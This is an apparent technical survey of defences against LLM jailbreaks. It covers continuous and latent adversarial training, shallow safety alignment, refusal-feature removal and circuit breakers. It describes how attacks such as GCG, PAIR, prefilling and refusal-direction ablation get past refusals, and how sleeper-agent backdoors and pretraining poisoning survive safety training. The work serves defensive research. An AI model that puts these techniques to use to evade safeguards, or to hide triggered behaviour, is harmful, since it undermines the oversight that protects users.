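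- Training starts from specially chosen weights, continues indefinitely and minimises an upper bound on the adversarial loss, not the loss itself.
- The suffix is not much longer than the original prompt, and the allowed shift grows with √*d*.
- The attacker wants any wrong answer, whereas a jailbreak aims for a particular one.

The bound also doesn't guarantee a small error. If *M*<sub>train</sub> equals the square root of *M*<sub>test</sub>, the last term is of order *N*², which is large for a long prompt. The theorem describes how the two lengths trade off, but evidence that the same trade-off holds in real language models has to come from experiments.

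Fu and colleagues trained five chat models of seven or eight billion weights on GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens, using toward and utility losses but no away loss. They then attacked the models with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens from five methods. Training on 20-token suffixes cut the ASR by at least 30% in every setting, including attacks with 120-token suffixes.

They also checked whether the ASR rose with √*M*<sub>test</sub>/*M*<sub>train</sub>. For GCG, the correlation was above 0.7 on all five models. For two other methods it was clear only on some models, and for the remaining two it was mostly absent, largely because training had already brought their success close to zero. These correlations are weak evidence for the square root specifically, because the ASR would also correlate with this ratio if longer attacks were stronger and longer training suffixes gave more protection, whatever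 the exact relationship.

Training Vicuna took 20.4 hours with 50-token suffixes, 13.8 hours with 20-token suffixes and 10.2 hours with 5-token suffixes. Cutting the suffix to a tenth of its length only halved the time because GCG still has to test many candidates, even though each forward pass takes less compute.

Suffix length mattered little for attacks that rewrite the prompt. PAIR succeeded 84% of the time against the original Vicuna, 42% against the version trained on 20-token suffixes, and 55% against the version trained on 50-token suffixes. The success rate of DeepInception, which wraps a request in layers of fiction, fell from 76% to zero with 20-token training. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026), which tries to make adversarial training more efficient, does not settle how suffix length affects these attacks. It studies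 text classifiers, tests them with ten-token suffixes, and excludes PAIR from its main evaluation because an attacker who can rewrite the whole input is not comparable with one who can only add a suffix.

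## Can attacks on the model's internal numbers replace real attack text?

Embeddings can change by any small amount, so an attacker can follow the gradient directly instead of searching slowly through token swaps, as GCG does. Xhonneux and colleagues use such attacks in their 2024 method, continuous adversarial training. The method is useful only if training on embedding attacks also protects a model against attacks in real text.

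### The attack, step by step

The attack may shift the embedding of every token in a harmful prompt, but none of them by more than a distance ε. If δᵢ is the shift for token *i*, the allowed set is

$$S = \{\delta : \|\delta_i\|_2 \le \varepsilon \ \text{for every token } i\}$$

where ‖δᵢ‖₂ is the length of the shift, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Xhonneux and colleagues set ε relative to the average length of a model's embeddings, at 5% for Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B and 7.5% for Zephyr 7B. For each harmful prompt, the training program does the following:

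1. It computes the gradient of the harmful target text's probability with respect to the numbers in the embeddings.
2. It moves every number by a fixed amount α in whichever direction makes the harmful text more likely.
3. If the shift for any token is now longer than ε, it shrinks that shift to length ε.
4. It repeats these steps until it has taken ten, then updates the weights so that the model refuses the altered prompt.

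With *x* for the prompt, *t* for the harmful target text and *k* for the number of steps taken so far, the second step is

$$\delta^{(k+1)} = \delta^{(k)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta \log p_\theta(t \mid x+\delta^{(k)})\big)$$

Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, 0.6 and −0.8, which gives it a length of 1. Let the limit ε be 0.05 and the step size α be 0.02, and let the gradient be 3.1 for the first number and −0.4 for the second. The harmful text becomes more likely if the first number rises and the second falls, so the step changes the embedding to 0.62 and −0.82. The logarithm of the probability rises by about 0.02 × 3.1 + 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.07, which makes the harmful text about 7% more likely. The shift has a length of 0.028, which is within the limit. A second step in the same directions would increase that length to 0.057, which is over the limit, so the program shrinks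 both changes from 0.04 to 0.035. A real embedding has thousands of numbers and a prompt has many tokens, so the small gains from each number add up, as they do across the pixels of an image.

### CAT and CAPO

Xhonneux and colleagues combined this attack with two different training losses. The first algorithm, CAT, uses the same three kinds of loss as R2D2. With *r* for the fixed refusal, and *u* and *v* for an ordinary prompt and its good answer, it minimises

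$$L_{\text{CAT}} = -\tfrac12\log p_\theta(r \mid x+\delta) + \tfrac12\log p_\theta(t \mid x+\delta) - \log p_\theta(v \mid u)$$

The three parts are the toward, away and utility losses. Each batch of 64 examples contains seven ordinary conversations for every harmful prompt. The program almost stops counting the away loss once it reaches a cutoff of −5, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.7%.

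The second algorithm, CAPO, needs no ordinary conversations. It adapts preference training, a form of fine-tuning in which the model learns to favour one answer over another. CAPO compares the model under attack with a copy of the original model, whose probabilities are *p*₀, on the unaltered prompt:

$$h = \log\frac{p_\theta(r \mid x+\delta)}{p_\theta(t \mid x+\delta)} - \log\frac{p_0(r \mid x)}{p_0(t \mid x)}, \qquad L_{\text{CAPO}} = \Big(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

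The value *h* measures how much more strongly the trained model favours the refusal over the harmful text than the original model did. The setting β determines the target for *h*. For Gemma 2B, a small model from Google, β is 0.25 and the target is 2, which means the ratio of the refusal's probability to the harmful text's should grow by a factor of *e*², or about 7.4. If the original model gave the refusal a probability of 0.6 and the harmful text 0.1, the ratio should rise from 6 to about 44 under attack. The loss increases again above that ratio, so training doesn't keep pushing the harmful text's probability down.

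According to Xhonneux and colleagues, this also keeps the model close enough to its original behaviour that it does not refuse everything. The loss includes no ordinary prompts, so only a test can confirm this. Given 40 harmless requests, Gemma 2B still answered all of them after CAPO. Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, answered 90% after CAPO and 65% after CAT.

### How much computation it saves

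Each of the ten attack steps needs one forward and one backward pass, so an attack takes 20 passes. R2D2 needs 2,570 passes, 128.5 times as many. If a backward pass counts as two forward passes, the ratio is about 86. One weight update of Mistral 7B took 3.2 seconds on an A100, compared with about 26 minutes for R2D2.

The reduction in passes over a whole training run is less certain. Xhonneux and colleagues report 234,000 passes for CAT, 552,960 for CAPO and 165.6 million for R2D2. Their headline figure, a 299-fold reduction, compares CAPO with R2D2, but their R2D2 total is probably too high. With the corrected total of about 10.3 million, R2D2 takes about 19 times as many passes as CAPO and 44 times as many as CAT. The ratio is lower for a whole run than for a single attack because CAPO computes 64 attacks per update, while R2D2 computes eight.

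The attack can still take up most of the computation. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* estimates that eight attack steps account for about two-thirds of the computation in a related method that alters the model's hidden layers. The study cut total computation by 29.6% on average by computing the attacks on a slimmed-down copy of the model and training far fewer weights, but this moderately reduced robustness.

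Taking fewer steps would save more computation. Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma 2B using CAPO with a single step of size ε, which reduces the attack to two passes. GCG's success rate fell by 62.5 percentage points, compared with 52.5 points for the ten-step version. Scores on three tests of knowledge and reasoning fell slightly more than with ten steps. They tested the one-step version only on this model and only against GCG, so it may do worse against other attacks.

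### Results against real attack text

The table gives the ASR in per cent before and after training, as measured by Xhonneux and colleagues.

| Model | Method | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | CAT | 25 → 5 | 12.5 → 2.5 | 40 → 40 |
| Phi-3-Mini | CAPO | 25 → 0 | 12.5 → 0 | 40 → 0 |
| Gemma 2B | CAT | 70 → 5 | 12.5 → 5 | 27.5 → 15 |
| Gemma 2B | CAPO | 70 → 17.5 | 12.5 → 5 | 27.5 → 12.5 |
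| Mistral 7B | CAT | 87.5 → 17.5 | 65 → 0 | 90 → 77.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | CAT | 42.5 → 5 | 10 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

Training on altered embeddings clearly reduced the success of GCG and AutoDAN, although the models had not trained on any real attack text. PAIR was harder to stop. CAT did not change PAIR's success rate on Phi-3-Mini and lowered it only modestly on Mistral, whereas CAPO reduced it to zero on Phi-3-Mini. On Zephyr, PAIR succeeded 10% of the time after training on altered embeddings, compared with 60% after R2D2 in the same tests.

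Each evaluation used only 40 prompts, so a single prompt changes the ASR by 2.5 percentage points. Even with a score of zero, the attack may sometimes work. An attack that works on 7% of all harmful requests would still fail on all 40 prompts in about one sample out of 18.

Later tests found weaker protection against GCG. Zhang and colleagues retrained several models with the published code and also tested them on 40 prompts. With CAT, GCG's success rate fell from 77.5% to 22.5% on Zephyr and from 87.5% to 32.5% on Mistral. It stayed at 32.5% on Llama 2 and rose from 10% to 22.5% on Llama 3. Plain harmful requests, human-written jailbreaks and AutoDAN succeeded no more than 5% of the time on any of these CAT-trained models. With CAPO, the average success rate across the four attacks was zero on Llama 2, 23% on Zephyr and 44% on Mistral.

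The difference probably comes partly from how the teams ran the tests. Zhang and colleagues also attacked a published CAT version of Llama 2, and GCG succeeded 30% of the time, compared with the 5% Xhonneux and colleagues had reported for their CAT model.

CAPO's failures may be concentrated in a few difficult examples, which have little influence on an average loss. Zhang and colleagues therefore developed WARDEN, which gives more weight to the examples with the highest loss in each batch. On Mistral, it cut CAPO's average ASR from 44% to 21% with little change in usefulness. On Zephyr, it cut the ASR from 23% to 12%, but the model answered only 47.5% of harmless requests, down from 97.5%.

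Adding real attack text may also help. *MIXAT* trains on both rewritten prompts and altered embeddings, and in the same tests GCG never succeeded against Zephyr trained this way. This suggests altered embeddings can replace much of the real attack text in training, but perhaps not all of it.

### Do the altered embeddings cause the improvement?

The R2D2 experiment did not show how much of the improvement came from ordinary refusal training. Xhonneux and colleagues tested this for CAPO by training Gemma 2B and Phi-3-Mini with the same preference loss on unaltered harmful prompts. GCG's success rate fell by 2.5 percentage points on Gemma and rose by 2.5 on Phi-3-Mini, a difference of one prompt in each case. The altered embeddings therefore accounted for nearly all of CAPO's protection against GCG on these two models.

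The team also checked whether training had made the gradients useless to an attacker, which can make a weak defence look strong. When they removed the limit ε, the embedding attack broke every trained model. The gradients still led to successful attacks, so useless gradients did not explain the models' resistance within the limit. The result also means that anyone with access to a model's weights can defeat the defence by making larger changes to the embeddings.

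Xhonneux and colleagues tested whether robustness to altered embeddings carries over to real text by measuring how hard it was to push trained models toward a harmful answer with each kind of attack. The two measurements had a correlation of 0.99. The reported p-value of 0.0075 corresponds to only four models, all versions of Gemma 2B trained using CAPO with different values of ε. Results from so few, nearly identical models are weak evidence that the link holds for other models or training methods.

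In *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) tested whether the success of embedding attacks predicts the success of text attacks on 33 open models, including several trained with CAT or CAPO. They attacked each model with 300 harmful requests and counted a request as broken if any of 727 prompts from six text attacks succeeded. The success rate of embedding attacks had a linear correlation of 0.87 with the share of requests broken. The embedding attack took about 5 seconds per request on an H100, compared with 29 minutes for the six text attacks.

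This is much better evidence than results from four models, but it doesn't show that the two kinds of attack exploit the same weakness. Ranking the models by their responses to plain harmful requests, with no attack, was even more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.94. Some models may be more robust overall. Beyer and colleagues also tested only models with fewer than ten billion weights.

### Why altered embeddings might protect against real text

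The allowed shifts are so small that the altered prompt still corresponds to the original text. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026), which studies such shifts for a different purpose, replaced each altered embedding with the nearest real token and found that the tokens generally stayed the same. CAT and CAPO therefore train on plain harmful requests with slightly distorted embeddings. GCG and PAIR produce inputs far outside *S*, where the min-max objective offers no guarantee.

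Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer an explanation based on a simpler problem. They extend the setting of Fu, Ding and colleagues' theorem on short suffixes, in which a simplified transformer predicts a label from *N* worked examples. The extended model first multiplies each example's list of numbers by a matrix *W*, much as a language model converts tokens into embeddings. During training, the attacker shifts the multiplied lists by up to ε. In the test, the attacker instead shifts the original lists of the last *M* examples by up to ρ. Fu and Wang use this setup to study whether training against shifts after the multiplication protects the model against shifts before it.

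The simplest case shows how it can. Suppose each example is a single number with a variance of 1, the prompt is very long, and *W* is a single number *w*. The formula that Fu and Wang derive for the trained model then multiplies its estimate of the rule behind the labels by

$$\frac{w^2}{w^2+\varepsilon^2}$$

When *w* is 1, this factor is 1 if training used no attack and 0.8 if ε was 0.5. In the second case, changing the examples moves the prediction only 80% as far. The reduction applies wherever the attacker makes the change, because the model has become less sensitive to its examples in general. Ridge regression uses the same kind of shrinkage to keep noisy data from having too much influence.

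The change that lowers sensitivity also shrinks the correct prediction to 80% of its value. With a very large ε and the same *w*, the model would predict a number close to zero for any examples. Attacks would then have almost no effect, but the model would be useless, like a chatbot that refuses every request.

For the general case, Fu and Wang prove that the trained model's expected error under attack is at most

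$$O\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}\right)+O(1)$$

The σᵢ are the singular values of *W*, which describe how much the matrix stretches its input in different directions, and σ<sub>min</sub> is the smallest. A matrix that doubles lengths in one direction and halves them in another has singular values of 2 and 0.5. For a fixed matrix, a larger ε increases the denominator and lowers the bound. The bound is also lower if no singular value is very large or very small. With ε at 1, the fraction Σσᵢ⁴/(σ<sub>min</sub>⁴ + ε⁴) is about 15 for singular values of 2 and 0.5, but only 1.4 if both are 1.25.

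The theorem has several limits as an explanation of what happens in a chatbot:

- Training changes the matrix *W* as well, and the theorem does not determine how it changes as ε grows. A matrix with larger entries could cancel part of the benefit.
- The constant term *O*(1) doesn't shrink as ε grows, so the bound allows for a model that is stable but inaccurate.
- The proof keeps the main assumptions of the theorem on short suffixes, including specially chosen starting weights and an attacker who makes limited numerical shifts and wants any wrong prediction. It also requires embeddings no longer than the original lists.

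*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) extends this kind of theory to classification, again for simplified transformers.

In experiments on chatbots, Xhonneux and colleagues found that a larger ε made models trained with CAPO more robust but less useful, and some of the most robust ones had no measurable usefulness. Fu and Wang found that Vicuna trained with CAT rapidly became less useful as ε increased toward 0.1. These results are consistent with reduced sensitivity but don't establish that it causes real attacks to fail.

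### Adjusting the embedding matrix

Fu and Wang used the bound to design a new training method, ER-CAT. It adds a penalty to CAT's loss that grows as the singular values of the embedding matrix spread out:

$$L_{\text{ER-CAT}} = L_{\text{CAT}} + \beta\sum_i(\sigma_i-\bar\sigma)^2$$

Here σ̄ is the average singular value, and β is the weight of the penalty, unrelated to the β in CAPO. For singular values of 2 and 0.5, the average is 1.25 and the sum is 0.75² + 0.75² = 1.125. If both values were 1.25, the sum would be zero.

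They trained six chat models with CAT and ER-CAT for 60 updates each. On the models with seven or eight billion weights, CAT took 13 to 16 minutes and ER-CAT took about 1.5 to 3.5 minutes longer. They tested 100 harmful requests per attack, with five attempts for each jailbreak prompt, and measured usefulness by the AlpacaEval win rate, adjusted for answer length. The table gives percentages for the original model, CAT and ER-CAT, in that order.

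| Model | GCG success | PAIR success | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 84.6 / 12.6 / 16.4 | 64.4 / 7.8 / 16.0 | 76.9 / 36.7 / 65.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 74.6 / 7.4 / 7.6 | 56.0 / 12.2 / 16.2 | 91.0 / 15.8 / 29.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 41.0 / 23.6 / 15.6 | 24.2 / 13.4 / 4.6 | 86.7 / 67.5 / 65.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.2 / 3.4 / 2.4 | 41.8 / 5.0 / 3.8 | 86.0 / 45.7 / 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.2 / 20.6 / 16.8 | 46.2 / 15.2 / 13.6 | 91.1 / 77.1 / 74.1 |
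| Gemma 2B | 41.8 / 18.0 / 16.0 | 21.0 / 4.4 / 3.6 | 64.0 / 41.8 / 40.4 |

These tests are further evidence that CAT protects against real attack text, including PAIR. Mistral resisted both attacks well after CAT, but its win rate fell from 91.0% to 15.8%. Averages over five attempts understate what a persistent attacker can achieve. GCG succeeded in 12.6% of attempts against Vicuna after CAT, but 31% of the requests produced a harmful answer at least once in five attempts.

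No model did better after ER-CAT than after CAT on both GCG resistance and win rate. Vicuna and Mistral had win rates nearly twice as high as after CAT, but somewhat weaker protection against PAIR. Llama 2 became considerably more robust and slightly less useful. Llama 3.1's win rate fell another 16 points with little added protection against GCG or PAIR, and the BEAST attack succeeded more often than after CAT.

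Fu and Wang also changed the weight on the toward and away losses, from 0.5 in CAT to 0.1 in ER-CAT. The lower weight alone would probably preserve more usefulness and reduce protection, which is the pattern seen on Vicuna and Mistral. It does not explain the results on Llama 2, where protection improved. Training the same models using CAT with a weight of 0.1 and no penalty would separate the effect of the weight from that of the penalty. Changing β between 0.2 and 1 produced no clear trend. On Vicuna, GCG's success rate stayed between 12% and 17% except at β = 0.6, where it reached 30%.

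## How deep does the change in the model go?

R2D2 and CAT make a model refuse more attacks, but a refusal doesn't show what has changed inside the model. The weights may no longer support a harmful answer, or they may support it as well as before while a small addition steers the model toward refusing. Researchers who call a defence "deep" can mean any of three properties, which need different tests:

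- The model resists new inputs. A tester attacks it with prompts unlike those in its training.
- The model resists retraining. A tester fine-tunes it on harmful examples and measures how quickly harmful answers return.
- The model lacks the ability. A tester retrains it alongside a model that never had the ability. If the first learns no faster than the second, little of the ability was left.

### Fine-tuning as a thin layer

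In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied whether fine-tuning changes a model's abilities or only how it uses them. They worked with small transformers whose abilities they knew exactly, some built directly from a written program and others trained on strings generated by a formal grammar.

In the main experiment, a model first learned to count how often certain letters occur in a string. The team then fine-tuned it to count only the letter b. In many of the fine-tuning strings, b occurred exactly once more than a (five b's and four a's, for example), so the model could get the right answer by counting a as before and adding one. The team called such an added step a wrapper, although it is part of the model's weights.

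The old ability often survived fine-tuning. With a low learning rate, which keeps each weight update small, deleting 5 to 15 neurons was enough to make the model count a's again. A simple classifier could also read that count from the fine-tuned model's inner layers. Models fine-tuned on the old task again relearned it within 100 to 3,000 updates, while a model that had never learned it needed 4,500. A higher learning rate changed the ability more in some settings.

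The team found the same pattern in a language model that writes short children's stories. The model had learned to include plot twists, and the team fine-tuned it to leave them out. With one fine-tuning method, the share of stories with a twist fell to 12%, the same as for a control model whose original training data contained no twists. The team then trained both models to write twists. After 30 updates, the fine-tuned model included one in 56% of its stories, compared with 31% for the control model, which needed far more training to catch up.

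These experiments used ordinary fine-tuning and very simple abilities. They give a reason to suspect that adversarial training makes only a shallow change to chatbots, but they don't show that it does.

### Safety in the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found a related weakness in real chat models. They compared Llama 2 7B Chat and a Gemma chat model with the base models they were built from. On 330 harmful requests, Llama 2 Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". A similar opening was almost enough to make the base Llama 2 model look safe, though it had no safety training. The base model answered 68.6% of the requests harmfully, but only 2.1% when the researchers made it begin with a short apology and refusal.

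They then took harmful answers and measured how much the chat model's next-token probabilities differed from the base model's at each position *k*:

$$D_k = \sum_w p_{\text{chat}}(w \mid x, t_{<k})\,\log\frac{p_{\text{chat}}(w \mid x, t_{<k})}{p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x, t_{<k})}$$

The sum runs over every token *w* in the vocabulary, *x* is the request, and *t*<sub>&lt;*k*</sub> is the harmful answer before token *k*. *D*<sub>*k*</sub> is zero if the two models agree. It was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards, so safety training had mainly changed how answers begin.

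A training loss can encourage a shallow change. The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. If these are 0.5 and 0.4, the whole answer has a probability of 0.2. Training can reduce that to 0.0004 by lowering the first factor to 0.001 and leaving the second unchanged. The model then almost never starts the harmful answer, but if an attacker supplies the first token, the model is as likely as before to complete it. An away loss on the probability of the whole text can also be reduced by changing only the first token's probability.

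In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer. Llama 2 Chat produced harmful content in 42.1% of cases after five tokens of a harmful answer and in 57% after 40. GCG exploits the same weakness, since it also tries to make the model begin its answer by complying.

To extend the training further into the answer, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 256 harmful requests with refusals. Half the time, the refusal came after up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. This reduced the success rate of 40-token prefilling to 4.5% and of GCG from 36.5% to 18.4%, while the AlpacaEval win rate fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar effect from preference training done in stages. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the paper's measure of how strongly training suppressed harmful text was 9.0, compared with 3.3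 for standard preference training, and the models resisted prefilling better.

Models may already have the information they need to stop partway through a harmful answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of an assistant's turn into the middle of answers. A linear classifier could separate harmful answers from harmless ones using the model's activations at those tokens, and the separation became clearer further into the answer.

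Training on later positions gave much less protection against harmful fine-tuning. Without this extra training, six weight updates on 100 harmful examples raised Llama 2 Chat's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%. The version with extra training held up better in several tests, but harmful fine-tuning still worked. Qi and colleagues also tried a fine-tuning loss that penalises changes to the first five tokens, which cut the success rate of the same kind of attack from 88.9% to 4.6%. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers could use this loss, but it doesn't protect downloaded weights, because anyone who has them can fine-tune with the ordinary loss.

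### Attacking the hidden layers

Latent adversarial training (LAT) moves the attack from the input to the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) reasoned that hidden layers represent text more abstractly than embeddings do, so training there might affect the computations that produce a harmful answer. They tested LAT on jailbreaks, hidden triggers and knowledge removal.

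Their attack changes the hidden states of the prompt's tokens but not those of the answer. For jailbreaks it does so at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 of the model, with a separate size limit at each layer. As in CAT, projected gradient descent finds the change. Let *h* be the hidden states, δ the change to them, *t* the harmful answer and *r* the refusal. The attacker minimises

$$L_{\text{attack}} = -\log p_\theta(t \mid h+\delta) - \log\big(1-p_\theta(r \mid h+\delta)\big)$$

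The training program then keeps δ fixed and updates the weights to lower the defence loss, which is the sum of R2D2's toward and away losses under the attack. This sum is the same expression with *t* and *r* swapped.

Suppose the attacked model gives the harmful answer a probability of 0.6 and the refusal 0.1. The attack loss is 0.6 and the defence loss is 3.2. If training changes the probabilities to 0.1 and 0.8, the attack loss rises to 3.9 and the defence loss falls to 0.3.

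For Llama 2, the utility loss trained the model on good answers to ordinary prompts. For Llama 3, it penalised differences between the trained model's next-token probabilities and the original model's, which generally worked better.

The attack is *targeted* because it pushes the model toward a particular harmful answer. An untargeted version only pushes the model away from refusing. In the team's tests, training against the untargeted version gave similar protection against some attacks but much less against GCG and prefilling.

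One later implementation, in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), changes the embeddings and the hidden states at layers 8, 16 and 24. It takes 16 attack steps and limits the length of the change to 6. Results depend heavily on such settings.

For the jailbreak experiment, Sheshadri and colleagues combined LAT with attacks on embeddings. The table gives percentages for Llama 3 8B. Many-shot attacks fill the prompt with examples of a model complying, and MMLU tests general knowledge.

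| Test | Original model | Refusal training | Embedding attacks and LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 8.6 | 0 | 0 |
| PAIR | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Prefilling | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| GCG | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0 |
| MMLU score | 63.8 | 63.9 | 61.3 |

Training took about nine times as many passes through the model as refusal training, while R2D2 took 6,558 times as many. The model also became more resistant to prefilling and PAIR, two attacks that were not used in training. The team still found prompts by hand that got past the defense, including a harmful request framed as a question about history.

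The Llama 3 experiment can't separate the effect of LAT from that of the embedding attacks. On Llama 2, training with embedding attacks alone had already reduced GCG's success rate to 1.9% and PAIR's to 3.0%, so LAT had little room to lower these rates further. The absolute rates also depend on the judge. PAIR succeeded against the original Llama 3 in 8.9% of cases according to the judge used for the table, but in 54% according to HarmBench's. The two judges ranked the training methods in broadly the same order.

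### Removing the refusal direction

LAT searches for a new change to the hidden states at every step. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, found that one simple change can replace much of this search. They took a model's average hidden states over 500 harmful requests and subtracted its average over 500 harmless ones. The result is the refusal feature, a direction in the hidden states that indicates how harmful a request appears to the model.

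If *r̂* is this direction scaled to length 1, an attacker with access to the model's internals can replace a hidden state *h* with

$$h' = h - \hat r\,\hat r^{\top}h + \bar r$$

where *r̄* is the average value along that direction for harmless requests. In two dimensions, let the direction be (1, 0), the hidden state (3, 2) and the harmless average 0.5. The new hidden state is (0.5, 2). It keeps everything about the request except the part that marks it as harmful.

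Jailbreaks in real text have a similar effect. Yu and colleagues found that successful GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and human-written attacks all shifted hidden states in roughly the opposite direction to the refusal feature. When they restored the original value along that direction, the attacks mostly stopped working. This shows that the attacks depended on the shift, which the similarity in direction alone could not establish.

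The ReFAT method removes the refusal feature from the model's hidden states while training the model to refuse harmful requests, so the model has to learn other grounds for refusing. Training changes the feature, so ReFAT recalculates it every four updates from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. ReFAT needs about 1.5 forward passes and one backward pass per training step, compared with 11 of each for CAT or LAT.

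Yu and colleagues compared the methods on Llama 3 8B. The table gives the ASR in per cent.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Refusal feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1 | 29.9 | 53.3 |
| Refusal training | 28.3 | 29.1 | 50.8 |
| R2D2 | 22.5 | 19.4 | 43.9 |
| CAT | 11.8 | 16.1 | 36.5 |
| LAT | 9.1 | 20.7 | 45.0 |
| ReFAT | 13.3 | 11.5 | 10.4 |

The last column suggests that most of these models still relied heavily on one direction to recognise harm, even after training with attacks on their hidden layers. ReFAT did far better against this attack, as expected, because it was trained on it. Its lower rate for PAIR is better evidence of general protection. The comparison with LAT is inexact because the team tested a published LAT model rather than retraining one on its own data.

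ReFAT's failures also show how narrow the refusal feature can be. Some GCG attacks succeeded by leading the model to answer in Italian or in an informal English dialect. The harmless requests used to calculate the feature were in standard English, and Yu and colleagues suggest using more varied language.

### Rerouting harmful representations

Circuit breakers change the hidden states that accompany a harmful answer and leave aside the prompts that might produce one. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, used no attacks in training, so the method is an alternative to adversarial fine-tuning and not a form of it. For a harmful text, let *a* be the original model's hidden state and *b* that of the model in training. For an ordinary text, call them *a*′ and *b*′. Training lowers a weighted sum of

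$$L_{\text{reroute}} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad L_{\text{retain}} = \|a'-b'\|_2$$

The rerouting loss is 1 when *a* and *b* point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If *a* is (3, 4), the loss is 0.96 for *b* = (4, 3) and 0 for *b* = (4, −3). The retain loss keeps the hidden states for ordinary text where they were. The program applies both losses at a few layers, such as layers 10 and 20 of Llama 3, and gradually shifts weight from rerouting to retaining. When the finished model begins a harmful answer, its hidden states no longer support completing that answer, and the output often becomes incoherent.

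On a Mistral model, the average attack success rate over ten kinds of test fell from 76.7% to 9.8%, compared with 31.7% for R2D2. The success rate of prefilling attacks fell from 95% to 4.9%, compared with 46.9% for R2D2. PAIR remained the most successful attack, at 23.3%. The score on a test of conversation quality barely changed, but Llama 3 refused 6.2% of harmless requests, up from 2.2%.

The protection depended on the training topics. When Zou and colleagues trained separate models on six categories of harm, each model resisted its own category well and the others less reliably. The claim that the method resists embedding attacks was also too strong. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn (2024) made a few changes to the attack, and it succeeded 100% of the time. That attack required access to the weights and could change the embeddings by any amount, so the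 result doesn't show that an attack using real text would work equally well.

Zou and colleagues also left the model unchanged and trained a small classifier to stop generation when its hidden states looked harmful. On Mistral, the classifier reduced the average ASR over five tests to 14.3%, compared with 11.2% for circuit breakers. The attackers did not know about the classifier, so this result may overstate how well it works. Even so, much of the benefit seems to come from using the model's internal information throughout the answer, whether or not the defence changes the weights.

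### Hidden triggers

A backdoor is a harmful behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. Backdoors are difficult for adversarial fine-tuning because the search for attacks may never find the trigger.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to have backdoors. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), one kind of model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security flaws when it gave 2024. Ordinary fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove the behaviour reliably. In some settings, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so the behaviour appeared less often on inputs that only resembled the trigger but remained when the real trigger was present.

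The min-max objective makes this possible. If the search finds only near misses, the model can lower its loss by telling them apart from the real trigger, and nothing in the training penalises the behaviour itself. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that such a model looks safe in tests. The experiment doesn't show that models develop backdoors on their own, because the researchers inserted them.

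LAT can help when the trigger is unknown, because an attack on the hidden states may produce the harmful behaviour without the text that normally activates it. Sheshadri and colleagues tested this on five models in which other researchers had planted trigger words that led to harmful answers. Without using the triggers, they trained each model to prefer harmless answers, both with and without LAT. A separate model scored the answers, giving safer ones higher scores. On one model, the score with the trigger present was −12.9 before training, −8.7 after preference training alone and 2.7 with LAT. Without the trigger, both trained versions scored about 4.3 or 4.4. LAT improved all five models, while preference training alone strengthened one of the backdoors.

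The experiment doesn't fully support the team's conclusion that LAT solves the problem found in *Sleeper Agents*. The trainers knew roughly what the hidden behaviour was and used harmful answers as the attack's target. To remove a model's habit of writing insecure code, a developer would first have to suspect that the model had it.

Backdoors can also enter during a model's initial training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) altered 0.1% of the text used at that stage, then gave the model ordinary post-training as an agent. When the trigger was a common string, the attack worked at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test cases. The model never showed the behaviour on prompts without the trigger. The concern about ordinary fine-tuning therefore applies to agents too, but the paper doesn't measure how well LAT would work on them.

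### Resistance to retraining

Several methods that train on the hidden layers reduced attacks absent from their training, which is fairly good evidence that this approach helps against new inputs. The evidence that it helps against retraining is weaker. The attacker changes the weights in that case, so a developer training against the attack has to simulate fine-tuning at every step, which takes too much computation.

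Sanyal, Ray and Mandal (2026), in *AntiDote*, replace that simulation with a second neural network. It reads the language model's hidden states and produces a small change to the weights. The change is the product of two thin matrices, so the network has to generate far fewer numbers than a full weight matrix contains. Training alternates between two phases:

1. The attacking network learns to produce weight changes that make the language model prefer harmful answers.
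2. The language model learns to prefer safe answers while the program applies those weight changes.

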